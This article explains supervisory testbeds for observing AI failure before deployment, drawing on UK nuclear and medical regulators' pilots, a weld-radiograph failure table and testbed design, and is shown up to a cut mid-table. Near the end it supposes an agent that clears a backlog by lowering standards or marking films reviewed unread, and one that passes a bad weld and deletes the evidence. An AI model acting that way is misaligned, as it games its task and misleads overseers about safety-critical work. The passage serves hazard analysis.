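# Supervisory testbeds for observing AI failure and unrecoverable behaviour before deployment

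## What a supervisory testbed is and why regulators want one

A supervisory testbed is a controlled environment in which both a regulator and the developer can observe how an AI system fails. The developer runs the system under conditions that seldom arise in ordinary use, including some that the developer expects to break it. The regulator watches what goes wrong, how long people take to notice, and whether they can fix it. The term has no settled legal meaning. Existing schemes serve parts of this purpose under names such as "regulatory sandbox" and "live testing", and they differ considerably in how much failure they let a regulator see.

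### A robot arm in a sealed box

Nuclear decommissioning illustrates the need fairly well. Technicians do some of it in gloveboxes, sealed containers that let a person handle hazardous material in a controlled atmosphere. Glovebox work is slow and tiring and puts people near radiation, so engineers would like a robot arm to do it, with an AI controlling where the arm goes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, two of the UK's main nuclear regulators, used such a machine as a worked example in their 2023 report on a pilot project, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. In one version they considered, a human moves the arms remotely and the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent a collision. In the other, the AI does the whole task while a human supervises from a distance. The main hazards in both are a leak into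 the environment and injury to the operator.

Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, described in more detail how such an accident might start. In one scenario, the arm is carrying an object and keeps moving even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox. In another, the arm picks up a radioactive object with the wrong gripper attached and spreads contamination inside the box. Both accidents can happen with the motors and joints in perfect order, because the system's internal record of the box doesn't match its actual state.

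These scenarios are hypothetical. Mulvana and colleagues took a real modified glovebox with two robot arms and analysed it as if an AI layer had been added. Robot arms are new to this setting even without AI. In July 2025, the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis announced in *RrOBO* that a team at the Sellafield nuclear site had fitted and operated an arm inside an active glovebox, the first time this had been done anywhere. The demonstration showed that engineers can safely retrofit an arm, but not what a learned controller would do with one. The operator and regulator of the first AI-steered glovebox would therefore have no record of past failures to learn from.

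### The main terms

A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can stop doing what it has to do. Mistaking one object for another is one failure mode of the arm, and grasping with the wrong gripper is another. The *operating envelope* is the range of inputs and conditions for which someone has established the system's performance. If the developer measured the arm's vision under bright, even light, a dimly lit box lies outside the envelope and the old results don't apply. When an operator moves an AI model to a new phase of work, ONR and the Environment Agency similarly advise assuming that the existing training data is inadequate until somebody demonstrates otherwise.

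*Performance degradation* is a fall in a system's measured performance below the level at which its owner accepted it. It can be sudden or gradual. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, cites a sudden case from medicine, in which AI devices for detecting a collapsed lung were highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second site with different patients. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the surroundings or the system that can cause degradation. For example, the arm's motors age and the lamps in the box fade. Either may happen for months before performance changes.

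A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave the system without harm while they decide what to do. An arm that has halted with an empty gripper, clear of the glovebox walls, is probably in a safe state, but one that has frozen while leaning on a wall is not, so stopping the machine and making it safe must be considered separately. *Unrecoverable behaviour* is behaviour after which no available intervention can return the system and its surroundings to an acceptable condition in time. For example, once the arm has breached the glovebox, the emergency stop may still work, but it cannot reverse the contamination.

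*Containment* means the measures that keep the effects of a test inside the test environment. For software, this might be a network with no route to the internet. Nuclear engineers also use the word for the physical barrier around radioactive material, and for a glovebox under test the two meanings are nearly the same. Participants in the 2023 pilot thought that autonomous operation would require replacing the ordinary glovebox with a barrier that could withstand every force they could postulate the arm exerting in a fault.

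### Why machine learning creates the need

Engineers have long tested dangerous machinery without any special arrangement for watching it fail alongside a regulator. Machine learning changes this because learned behaviour is harder to inspect. In conventional software, programmers write the logic as instructions that other people can read, whereas a neural network acquires its behaviour from training data and stores it as numerical weights. Borg (2020), in *The AIQ Meta-Testbed*, points out that safety standards require code review and code coverage testing (checking that the tests have exercised every part of the program), but neither applies to hundreds of millions of such weights. For the learned part of an AI system, reviewers have therefore lost one of their two main tools and are left with testing, which Borg describes as learning about a system by executing it. They can and should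 still read the system's ordinary code, of which there is plenty, though reading code was never enough to assure conventional software either.

The usual way of testing learned systems is also poorly suited to safety. A developer runs the model on data held back from training and reports the percentage of correct answers. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object that this treats every example and every error as equally important. In their example, a self-driving car's misclassifying a can on the street matters much less than its misclassifying a pedestrian. A model with 99% accuracy may have a severe vulnerability in the other 1%, which the average does not reveal.

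Average accuracy can be badly misleading. Suppose one controller for the glovebox arm gets 1% of its grasps wrong, and every error is a dropped swab. A second controller gets 0.1% wrong, and every error tears the box. Over 10,000 grasps, the first drops 100 swabs and the second causes ten breaches, yet the second has the better accuracy score, 99.9% against 99%. Accuracy depends only on how probable errors are, but the operator cares about something closer to the sum Σ pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th kind of error and cᵢ is the harm it does.

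Estimating that sum is hard because the most harmful errors are often rare. The specialists in the nuclear pilot did not think it was currently possible to put any reliability figure on an AI component. ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that where the consequences of failure are significant, the user should set the probability of the AI component failing to 1 and analyse the rest of the system on that basis. This seems to me the strongest argument for a testbed, and it doesn't depend on assuming that AI fails often. If the analysis starts from failure, someone needs to know what failure looks like and how the surrounding equipment and people respond.

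Operating experience would normally supply that knowledge, but ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) records only limited deployment of AI in nuclear operations, particularly in safety-related functions. Waiting for more experience could mean discovering failures only after they cause harm. The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, concluded in *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) that people often detect drift in medical AI only after it has done harm, if at all.

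A regulator could respond by keeping AI out of dangerous places, and sometimes that is the right answer. Mulvana and colleagues found that, in a significant number of the cases they analysed, pre-defined behaviour could easily replace autonomous decisions. But existing methods also fail. The 2023 pilot used a figure of roughly 90% for the probability that human inspectors, aided by modelling, detect a structural defect in nuclear plant. Where AI might improve on that, refusing to use it could mean missing defects that it would have found.

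### Three activities called sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a time-limited scheme in which a firm develops or tests an innovation under a regulator's supervision. The definition does not require anyone to run the system, and in practice the term covers three quite different activities.

ONR's AI sandboxes have been structured discussions in which regulators, site operators and specialists examine a mock *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use; in the mock version, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The participants take claims such as "the system meets the requirements in the future" and ask what evidence would support them and whether anyone could obtain it. This shows the regulator the developer's reasoning, including its gaps. The exercise is useful and takes few resources, and it can be done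 before anyone has built anything. But it can only deal with failures that somebody in the room thinks of. The MHRA runs the same kind of event under the misleading name "simulation". The NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* describes it as a discussion-based workshop in which experts work through realistic case studies.

Running the system in an artificial environment lets a regulator observe its behaviour directly. The MHRA calls this "virtual" testing. In one trial, the company AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to a language model, with and without a component that makes the model base its answers on published clinical guidelines. The model produced 23 hallucinations, meaning fabricated or unsupported statements, without the component and none with it. The MHRA could inspect the wrong answers one by one, repeat a question to see whether the answer changed, and attribute the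 improvement to the component, none of which is possible in a workshop. However, after a further year of trials, the regulator concluded in *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce performance in real use.

*Live testing* is limited use of a system with real users or in real operations, under agreed safeguards and supervision. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), offers it to firms that are ready to use AI in live markets, and runs a separate "Supercharged Sandbox" for firms that are still experimenting. The second group of firms in live testing, which includes Barclays and UBS, began in April 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. Live testing lets a regulator see how customers and staff respond to a system and how the system handles inputs that no test designer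 would have made up, but a failure can hurt real people.

The MHRA also uses an intermediate arrangement, usually called shadow running. The AI runs in a hospital alongside doctors, using real, anonymised patient data, but nobody uses its output to make decisions about patients. The regulator sees realistic inputs at much lower risk, but learns less about how people would act if they relied on the AI's answers. That gap matters because people can rely on an AI too much. The company Newton's Tree found a pattern of over-reliance at one of two hospital sites where it tried out a monitoring tool, and the causes included fatigue, time pressure and distraction.

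Running a system in an artificial environment is the closest of these activities to a supervisory testbed, provided that the regulator watches and the developer is willing to let the system fail. Discussing a mock safety case helps to decide what to test, and live testing comes after the testbed. The EU's AI Act has a single definition of "AI regulatory sandbox" that covers activities from development to testing in real-world conditions, so a scheme's name is a poor guide to what its regulator has observed.

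### Where the idea came from

The supervisory half of the idea comes from finance. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin follows earlier researchers in dating the regulatory sandbox to the UK's regulation of financial technology in 2016. He lists less legal uncertainty and more venture investment as its benefits in that period. Both concern the commercial question of whether, and on what terms, a new product can reach the market. A sandbox can answer that question well without anyone seeing the product fail. Regulators in transport, energy, telecommunications and health later adopted sandboxes too.

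The testbed half belongs to engineering, where the main concern is how a thing performs. Borg defines a testbed as a controlled environment for evaluating technical concepts. He planned one to evaluate testing methods, in which engineers would deliberately introduce faults into a machine learning system and see which methods detected them. Work in this tradition covers how to cause failures in detail, but it doesn't require a regulator to be present.

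Huang came close to combining the two in January 2022, when he proposed a US government testbed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It would have examined AI systems that agencies buy to serve the public, such as tools for finding people eligible for benefits. Each agency would submit a description of the model and its training data. A mixed team of specialists would then choose the tests case by case and issue a report card on how the model could malfunction and how to monitor it after deployment. NIST later gained a body for evaluating AI, the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its best-known work concerns the most capable commercial models rather than the software agencies use to deliver benefits.

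### What a testbed is for

Testbeds and the safety work around them are expensive. Mulvana and colleagues expected an AI safety case to roughly double the time a project spends on safety assurance, at least in the short term. Three aims might justify the expense: finding failure modes, detecting degradation and loss of recoverability, and giving institutions experience of failure.

The useful measure of how well a testbed finds failure modes is how many it finds that nobody had listed. It is hard for the people who write a list to check that it is complete. The method that Mulvana and colleagues followed gave no guidance on confirming that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review. Running the machine provides a check that doesn't depend on what reviewers can imagine.

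Detecting degradation depends partly on deciding which changes matter. MHRA repeatedly found that statistical significance differs from clinical importance. With enough data, a trivial decline will be statistically significant, while a dangerous change in a rare type of case may go undetected. Recoverability must be measured separately because it can be lost while performance stays good. For example, the glovebox arm might grasp as accurately as before while a worn brake makes its emergency stop too slow to prevent a breach.

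Giving people experience of failure is the aim that a written report serves least well. Participants in the nuclear pilot wanted operators to begin with "a spirit of distrust" towards the AI, but admitted that people tend to trust technology. MHRA has seen the same tendency in medicine, where users may check a device's output less carefully once it has been right for a while. People find it hard to keep distrusting a machine that nobody has seen go wrong. The Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years before the nuclear regulators asked its advice, told them to expect a high failure rate among applications, but said the process still revealed problems and benefits quickly. Operators and inspectors will learn little about failure from a testbed where everything passes.

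## Choosing the system and the failures to look for

A testbed can reveal unexpected failures, but only under conditions its builders thought to reproduce. Before building anything, they need to choose a system and a particular use for it, and work out which failures would matter in that use. The UK's nuclear regulators have described a method for most of this, which they tried in a 2023 pilot and a follow-up project that ended in March 2026. Participants write a problem statement, draft a mock safety case, and analyse the hazards of each way of deploying the system. Testbed builders also need to turn each hazard into a failure they can produce and observe.

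In both projects, the regulators examined AI systems on paper, and nobody ran one until it failed. The findings are a good guide to what a testbed should test for, but weak evidence about how the systems would behave.

### The problem statement

ONR and the Environment Agency drew on a panel of AI experts, which first met in March 2022 and decided that discussing particular applications would be more useful than discussing AI in general. Panel members proposed examples, scored them and kept two: inspecting nuclear structures for defects, and controlling a robot in a glovebox. The problem statements followed a short template covering what participants wanted to explore, why it would help, why it is difficult now, and what a workshop could contribute.

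Participants had to rewrite both statements. The glovebox proposal originally called for real-time AI "to optimise robotic movements", which they found too vague and too simple to teach them much. The new version specified highly radioactive material, named the main hazards, and described the assisted and autonomous modes of operation.

The inspection proposal, by contrast, tried to cover too much, including computer models of ageing plant and estimates of how long components would last. Participants moved those subjects to a separate workshop and kept the narrower question of whether AI could help inspectors find defects before a structure fails. The AI would have to beat the human inspectors' detection rate of about 90%. The statement also described two possible roles for the AI. An "advisor" recommends places to inspect, and its mistakes may waste an inspector's time. A "supervisor" can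 also decide that a place needs no inspection, so a mistake can leave a crack that nobody looks for.

A statement this specific also helps show whether a system is worth putting in a testbed. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), one of two research reports the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, recommends starting deployment with systems that pose minimal safety risk. That is sensible for deployment but a poor way to choose a system for a testbed, because a system with no safety role has few failures that a safety regulator needs to see. If containment works, a testbed can run a riskier system well before anyone would be willing to deploy it.

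### The mock safety case

An industry forum paid Adelard to draft a mock safety case for the pilot. The draft used a standard structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that must be shown to be true, such as "the arm cannot breach the glovebox". Evidence is material that supports the claim, such as a measurement of the arm's maximum force. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough.

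Adelard's top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. For this to be true, the system must meet its requirements, and meeting them must be enough to make it acceptable. Adelard then divided the claim about meeting requirements into meeting them initially and meeting them in the future.

Asking how each claim could be false identifies a group of failures to look for. For example, the written requirements for the glovebox arm might cover only collisions and speed. An arm that processes material quickly without touching the walls would meet them, even if it raised far more radioactive dust than a technician would. Testing the arm against its requirements would not reveal this problem, because the requirements themselves are incomplete. The pilot's participants suggested monitoring for this kind of side effect, including unexpected amounts of dust or waste.

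ONR first planned three workshops that would develop the cases in increasing detail. After advice from the expert panel, it realised that serious problems might then emerge only near the end, so it changed the order. Participants in one "sprint" workshop surveyed both applications and picked four difficult topics for each. Specialists then examined those topics in "deep dives". They also considered, for each part of the case, whether a lack of evidence would rule out deployment. Groups of about 15 people worked best, and the project took eight months.

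The notes from the sprint show why it helps to put different specialists in one room. One participant asked whether the arm had a safe state. Another suggested that a strong robot could change the form of nuclear material, or bring in a substance that slows neutrons, and so risk an uncontrolled chain reaction. The problem statement had mentioned only leaks and injury to the operator. A third participant asked how to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis on machine learning. In this standard method, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It works less well when a part is a neural network.

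### Hazard analysis for a learned system

The pilot's participants recommended a separate hazard analysis for each way of deploying a system. They had sketched four workflows for structural inspection. In the existing one, a panel of experts considers the inspection results and decides what to do. In the other three, the AI would give the panel an additional input, bypass the panel and make decisions that people can review, or monitor the structure continuously and make decisions that nobody reviews.

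The consequences of missing a crack depend on the AI's role. If the AI only informs the panel, the experts may still spot the crack in the other results. If nobody reviews the AI's decisions, there is no obvious point at which anyone would spot it. But involving the panel introduces other failures. For example, the experts may defer to the AI, particularly if they have to justify overruling it.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the other research report for ONR, explains why the AI component is hard to analyse. Analysts normally start from what a component should do and work out what happens if it does something else. A requirement such as "identify people in an image" gives little guidance on a half-hidden figure in poor light. The training examples settle such cases, so they become the real specification, and they may not match what the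 designer meant. Adelard argues that if engineers could define the right output for every input, they could probably write conventional software to produce it. Engineers also cannot trace a wrong output back through a neural network as they would trace a fault to a broken relay.

Adelard therefore advises analysing the whole system, including its users and data sources, before turning to the AI component. The analysts first define the system's boundary, then model the system from several viewpoints, such as the flow of data and the operator's tasks. Next they go through each model with guidewords, which are prompts such as "more", "less" and "other" that help people think of deviations. For the glovebox, "more" might mean more force than the operator intended, and "other" might mean a different object from the one the camera identified. Finally, they decide which risks to accept and what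 should trigger a fresh analysis.

Adelard also distinguishes between causes, pathologies and symptoms. A cause is a gap in the data, algorithm or software. A pathology is the unwanted behaviour that results, such as a consistent bias towards one answer. A symptom is something a person or a monitor could observe. Some pathologies have no symptom, because a plausible wrong answer looks just like a right one. Closer monitoring will not reveal these, so the testbed has to supply inputs whose correct answers are already known.

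Adelard ranks the failures on a list by how much each one affects safety functions and by whether monitors or people would detect it.

| Effect on safety functions | Risk if detectable | Risk if undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

These scales omit frequency because Adelard considers it hard to determine. For instance, nobody may know how often a model will receive inputs unlike its training data, and that frequency can change whenever the developer retrains the model. The ranking is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but it requires people to judge in advance which failures they would detect. They may well be wrong, so the testbed should check whether operators notice the failures they say they would.

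### Assuming that the AI fails

The pilot's participants declined to put a reliability figure on the AI in the glovebox, and they worried that a number would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard rating of how dependable a safety function is, had also failed. ONR and the Environment Agency instead proposed setting the AI's probability of failure to 1 where the consequences are significant, so that the rest of the system has to provide the protection.

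Let p be the probability that the AI fails during an operation, and let q be the probability that the surrounding protection doesn't prevent harm if the AI fails. The probability of harm from AI failure is then p × q, which cannot be more than q because p cannot be more than 1. An operator who can estimate q therefore has an upper limit on the risk without knowing anything about p.

The glovebox suits this approach well. With the stronger barrier recommended in the pilot, even a very bad controller could not push the arm through the wall. Estimating q then depends on the motors and materials, which engineers understand. The pilot's participants also suggested other protection that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a conventional system that checks each movement. They suggested separate ways of detecting a failed camera or lamp, because they thought it would be difficult to train the AI to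 recognise those faults.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of q, which is hard to estimate when the protection is a person. An operator will be alert if the AI fails constantly but may hardly be looking if it last failed a year ago, so a test with frequent failures will underestimate q. A testbed should therefore measure q with people who have become used to the AI being right, by placing occasional failures in long stretches of normal work.

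The AI can also fail in more than one way. The glovebox arm could freeze, push too hard or pick up the wrong object, and a strong wall protects only against pushing too hard. Analysts need to apply the rule to each failure on their list separately.

Assuming that the AI will fail creates a more serious difficulty when the AI is being used because it might be more reliable than what it replaces. Adelard identifies three ways to justify using an AI component despite its failures: the wider system can tolerate them, other parts prevent them from causing harm, or the AI removes greater risks than it adds. Assuming failure helps with the first two justifications but makes the third impossible, because an AI that always fails removes no risk.

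Assuming that the AI fails can block a change that would improve safety. Suppose a structure has 100 defects, of which human inspectors would find 90 and an AI would find 95. If the operator replaces the inspectors with the AI, the safety case has to assume that nobody finds any defects. The regulator would have to reject the proposal, even though it would have reduced the number of missed defects from ten to five. If the AI instead works alongside the inspectors, the operator can still count on the 90, and any others the AI finds are a bonus, provided that the inspectors stay as careful as before. The rule therefore favours using AI alongside people over replacing them, which is safer but gives up much of the saving.

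Passing this test doesn't justify using the AI either. UK operators have to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Adelard points out that if every possible output is safe, the AI could just as well be a random number generator, so the operator still has to show that the AI does the job better than the alternatives.

ONR and the Environment Agency proposed the assumption as a conservative measure until better techniques are available, which is probably the right way to treat it. It is useful for designing protection, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a more accurate inspector is worth having. That decision requires measuring the AI's performance within a stated operating envelope, although statistical limits restrict how much reliability a test can establish.

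### The follow-up project

ONR's second project ran for seven months from September 2025, and ONR announced the report, dated April 2026, in May. More than 20 participants from ten partner organisations worked on four industrial examples (ONR, 2026). The project covered only supervised computer vision, in which a model learns from images that people have labelled. Each model would perform a single task and stop learning before anyone used it.

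The format was similar to the pilot's, with short online workshops before a full day in person, but operators supplied much more detail about their plans. Two of the four examples concerned weld radiographs and two concerned nuclear waste. The nuclear waste examples show how to find failures from a description of a workflow, before there is anything to test.

In one, a camera would film drops of radioactive sludge. The AI would estimate from their shape how runny the sludge is, then advise an operator on how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target was to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the errors vary randomly from drop to drop. If they do, comparing three drops would expose many of them. But if the lighting makes a whole batch of sludge look too runny, the AI will make the same error on all three drops,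 and comparing them won't reveal it.

In the other, the AI would pick particular items out of mixed waste, and a gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. ONR records that the existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, while the AI's detection performance was about 80%. The detector should catch an item the AI picks by mistake. But going by that description, an item the AI misses would never reach the detector, so a hazard analysis would need to establish what else could catch it.

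ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a modest finding. It rested on limited information, and ONR added that whether each system could meet its safety requirements would depend on the detailed design. Several of the technical findings are more useful for planning a testbed:

- Incomplete requirements make it difficult to identify failures, because the risk assessment has no clear reference point.
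- Developers have to choose a balance between false alarms and missed defects, and should do so when they write the requirements.
- A system that moves to a new application needs a new assessment, even if the task looks similar.
- Suppliers may treat their models and training data as intellectual property, which can leave the operator without evidence about a system for which it remains legally responsible.

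ONR also found that there may be too few real defects. Nuclear welders do careful work, so they produce few bad welds for a model to learn from. A developer who uses most of them for training then has few left for testing. ONR suggests considering data from other applications, or synthetic data. Both could mislead, because radiographs from another site may show a different metal or use a different exposure, and synthetic defects reflect somebody's idea of what defects look like. A testbed could also commission welds with deliberate flaws, which would cost more but would provide real radiographs of known flaws.

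Adelard, in research that ONR published in the same period, is more pessimistic about AI components. It judges that they cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and that for all but the simplest applications the difficulties of specifying and testing them effectively cannot be overcome with available technology. The findings are compatible because ONR's project covered narrow tasks in which other safeguards would catch some of the AI's mistakes. But together they suggest that ONR's relatively encouraging conclusion depends more on those safeguards than on the models.

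### A failure table for weld radiographs

Nuclear operators X-ray welds to make sure they won't leak. A radiographer now examines the films for defects such as pores and lack of fusion, where the metal has not joined properly. In the system ONR describes, one model would separate clear films from those with defects, and another would classify the defects as acceptable or actionable. The radiographer would review the films with actionable defects but only a sample of the rest. The target, which is the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence.

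The 90% target applies to the two models combined. If the first finds 90% of actionable defects and the second correctly grades 90% of those, the pair catches only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). To meet the target, each would need to reach about 95%.

The developers also trained and tested the models only on images of defects. Such a test cannot measure how often the system raises a false alarm on a sound weld, and most welds are sound. If ten of 1,000 welds were defective, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms, roughly five for each defective weld.

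The table below is a hypothetical failure table for this system. The times are rough guesses, and a real table would need figures from the plant.

| Failure | Cause | Visible sign | Consequence | Time to harm | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears a film that shows lack of fusion | Few real examples in training | None, unless someone re-reads the film | Defective weld enters service and may leak | Months or years | Repair the weld while it is accessible; later, shut down and inspect |
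| AI grades an actionable defect as acceptable | Experts labelled borderline cases inconsistently | Unusually many defects graded just inside the limit | Defective weld enters service and may leak | Months or years | Re-grade stored films and repair affected welds |
| AI misses more defects across a whole batch | New scanner or exposure setting | Sudden change in the share of films cleared | Many defective welds enter service | Months or years, but the batch grows daily | Return to human reading and re-read every film since the change |
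| AI flags sound welds | No sound welds in the training images | Backlog of flagged films | Needless repairs and hurried reviews | Days | Adjust the threshold or return to human reading |
| Radiographer approves results without looking properly | Long run of correct results | Shorter reviews and no disagreements | Reviews stop catching the AI's errors | Months | Retrain staff, if enough of them can still read films unaided |
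| Software attaches a result to the wrong weld | Ordinary programming error | Film and weld numbers disagree | Bad weld passes and good weld goes for repair | Months or years | Trace the records and X-ray both welds again |

The first failure deserves the most attention because it has no visible sign and becomes harder to correct over time. Before the plant starts up, correcting it means repairing a weld, but once the pipe carries radioactive material, the repair could require shutting down the plant and exposing workers to radiation.

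If the AI fails completely and clears every film, a radiographer who checks 10% of the films, with a 90% chance of spotting each defect, will catch only 9% of defects. The sample could still show that the AI has failed. People could then re-read the other films, but only if somebody has kept those films and knows when the failure began.

The table would change if the AI were deployed differently. ONR mentions that robots could eventually machine and weld while the AI inspects. The next layer of metal might then cover a defect before a radiographer had sampled the film. The cause and the missing sign would be the same, but the time when the weld is cheapest to repair might last only minutes.

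Each row of the table then becomes a requirement for the testbed. To reproduce the batch failure, for example, the developer needs control of the scanner settings and a supply of *seeded cases*, which are test inputs with known answers placed among ordinary ones. Radiographers should work at their normal pace, without knowing when the change will come. The developer and regulator should agree beforehand on what counts as failure, such as detection falling below 90%, and then record how long people take to notice and whether they identify every affected film.

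Some failures on the list will be hard to test this way. For example, radiographers may gradually lose the ability to read films unaided, but no test lasting a few months is likely to show it. Such a failure should stay on the list with a note that nobody has tested it, so that a regulator doesn't mistake a missing test for a pass.

### Older taxonomies and newer agents

General lists of AI failures can help people fill in such a table. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard University, is an influential early example. It separates intentional failures, which an attacker causes (by corrupting the training data, for instance), from unintentional ones, which might occur because conditions in use differ from those in training. Going through the list could remind the team testing the weld system that someone might tamper with its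 labels, a possibility the table above leaves out.

But a general list is not enough to fill in the last three columns, because the consequence, the time to harm and the way back depend on where the model sits in the system and what surrounds it. The lists are also still incomplete. In 2026 Adelard was still calling for research to establish a broad base of AI pathologies and matching guidewords.

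The table is harder to write for an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions. The weld system has only a few possible outputs, so people can list the wrong ones. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions open to a fully autonomous system, let alone work out which are safe. Instructions to an agent are also easy to get wrong, because they state a goal and leave out much that a human would take for granted. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of unread films. The agent could lower the standard for a clear result, or mark the films as reviewed without reading them. Anyone watching only the backlog would think the agent had done well.

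Supervisors may also be unable to tell whether an agent's strange opening moves are part of an unusual but sound plan or a sign that it has gone wrong. Stopping the agent too readily loses the benefit of using it, but waiting for clear evidence may let it do something irreversible. An agent's time to harm should therefore be measured to the first step that nobody can undo, which may come long before any visible damage.

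Adelard expects fully autonomous systems to be usable only where they have no safety significance or where external constraints limit what they can do. Hazard analysis can start from those limits. Analysts who cannot list an agent's plans can list its permissions, such as reading films, editing the weld register and ordering repairs, and ask what would happen if it misused each one. They also need to consider combinations of permissions, because an agent that can both edit the register and delete films could pass a bad weld and destroy the evidence needed to find it.

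## Building the test environment

Each failure on the list needs an environment where it can happen and be observed. The builders have to decide how much of the real workplace to reproduce, what to record, what testers can change and whether they can repeat a run, and who keeps the test data. These choices determine the testbed's cost and limit the conclusions anyone can draw from its results.

### How much of the workplace to reproduce

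*Fidelity* is how closely the environment matches the real setting, and it can be high in one respect and low in another. A simulated glovebox might look realistic through the arm's camera but have walls that bend in ways real walls don't. It would be useful for finding cases where the arm misidentifies objects, but not for finding breaches.

A *simulation* is usually the cheapest option, and a simulated robot arm can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the physics may be wrong. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot controller that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The tests missed the problem because the simulation idealised the gripper and left out timing delays. Builders can check a simulation against reality with methods such as SIMPLER, which compares how the same controllers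 rank on matched real and simulated tasks. If the rankings agree, the simulation is useful for choosing between controllers on those tasks, although the top-ranked controller may still be unsafe around people.

A *digital twin* is a model linked to a particular machine by a flow of data. It lets testers replay what the machine did, including events that nobody would have thought to simulate. But the twin becomes inaccurate if someone feeds it false readings or recalibrates a sensor without updating the twin. A two-way link can also carry a command from the test to the real machine, so a one-way link is safer when testers only need to observe.

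A *physical replica* of the glovebox, with the same arm and harmless dummy materials, has real forces, friction and delays, but it is slow and expensive to run, and the arm can break it. A cheaper compromise is a *hardware-in-the-loop* rig, in which engineers connect the real controller to simulated surroundings, so they can measure the controller's actual delays. Errors in the simulation remain.

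For a system that only reads images, the best choice is often a *copy of production*, which has the same software and review screens and uses copies of real films. It can expose ordinary errors that a simulation would probably leave out, such as attaching a result to the wrong weld. But sensitive data, working passwords and live network connections may be copied along with the software.

Many systems need more than one of these environments. Singh and colleagues point out that testers can't recover the details of an unlogged software error from a real-world trial, or use a simulation to establish how fast a physical relay responds.

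### Recording, varying and repeating

*Observability* is how much of what happened people can reconstruct from the records. Suppose the glovebox arm swings towards a wall and stops just short. The controller may have corrected itself, a supervisor may have pressed the stop button, or the rig may have limited the motor. These cases have very different implications for safety, and testers can tell them apart only if the records share a clock. Testers also need the right answers from a source other than the AI, because a detector scored against its own labels can appear accurate while missing real defects. Detailed logs take up storage and may contain personal data or trade secrets. Summaries take up less space, but they rarely contain what someone needs to explain a failure that nobody expected.

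*Controllability* is how much testers can vary. For the weld system, they might change the exposure, the scanner, the type of defect, the share of defective welds and the pace of work. Five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations, and testing 30 films in each would take more than 30,000 films, so testers have to choose which combinations to test. For conventional inspection, CEN (2004), the European standards committee, advises identifying the "essential parameters", the features of the test, the component and its flaws that significantly affect the outcome. Even a large number of tests can leave out important ones. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving simulation that varies the weather extensively but never combines a half-hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. Testers should record the conditions they left out as well as those they tried.

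*Repeatability* means testers can return to the same starting state and run the test again. This lets them find the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time, and check whether a fix works. They must keep the exact versions of the model, the software and the test files, which is hard when a supplier hosts the model and can update it between runs. Some AI systems also give different answers to the same input, so testers have to repeat each run many times and compare failure rates.

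People can't be reset between runs. A radiographer may remember a film with an unusual flaw, so a second run needs different films of similar difficulty. Repeatability also doesn't make a test realistic, since a simulation with the wrong friction will give the same wrong answer every time.

### The AI Sandboxes framework

No testbed will be excellent in all these respects, so developers and regulators need a way to decide what conclusions an imperfect one can support. Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe proposed a framework for this in June 2026. They use "AI sandbox" to mean a controlled environment with boundaries, monitoring, ways to intervene and preserved records. The term is broader than "supervisory testbed" because a sandbox need not involve a regulator.

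They describe a sandbox as a list of eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

For the weld system, U is the pair of models under test, and E is the environment, including the films and the review office. B is the boundary that separates the test from the working plant. C is everything testers can vary, M is the measurements, and I is the means of intervening, such as returning to human reading. A is the archive of records, and R is the risk that remains because the test didn't cover it. Writing the list out makes gaps easier to spot, such as a detailed E with no plan for A.

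Singh and colleagues then separate test observations from claims about deployment. For example, "The system found 95% of the defects in these films" is an observation, while "The system will find at least 90% of the defects at this plant" is a deployment claim that depends on assumptions, such as that the test films resemble the plant's own. They rate the evidence for a deployment claim on fifteen dimensions.

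| Dimension | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Do the sensor readings and surroundings match the real ones? |
| Controllability | Can testers vary the conditions that matter? |
| Observability | Do the records contain what someone would need to explain a failure? |
| Containment | Do tested barriers limit the harm a run can do? |
| Reproducibility | Can someone else repeat the run from the preserved files? |
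| Scenario portability | Does a test keep its meaning when moved to another tool? |
| Timing fidelity | Are the delays and deadlines realistic? |
| Network realism | Do the connections and traffic match those in use? |
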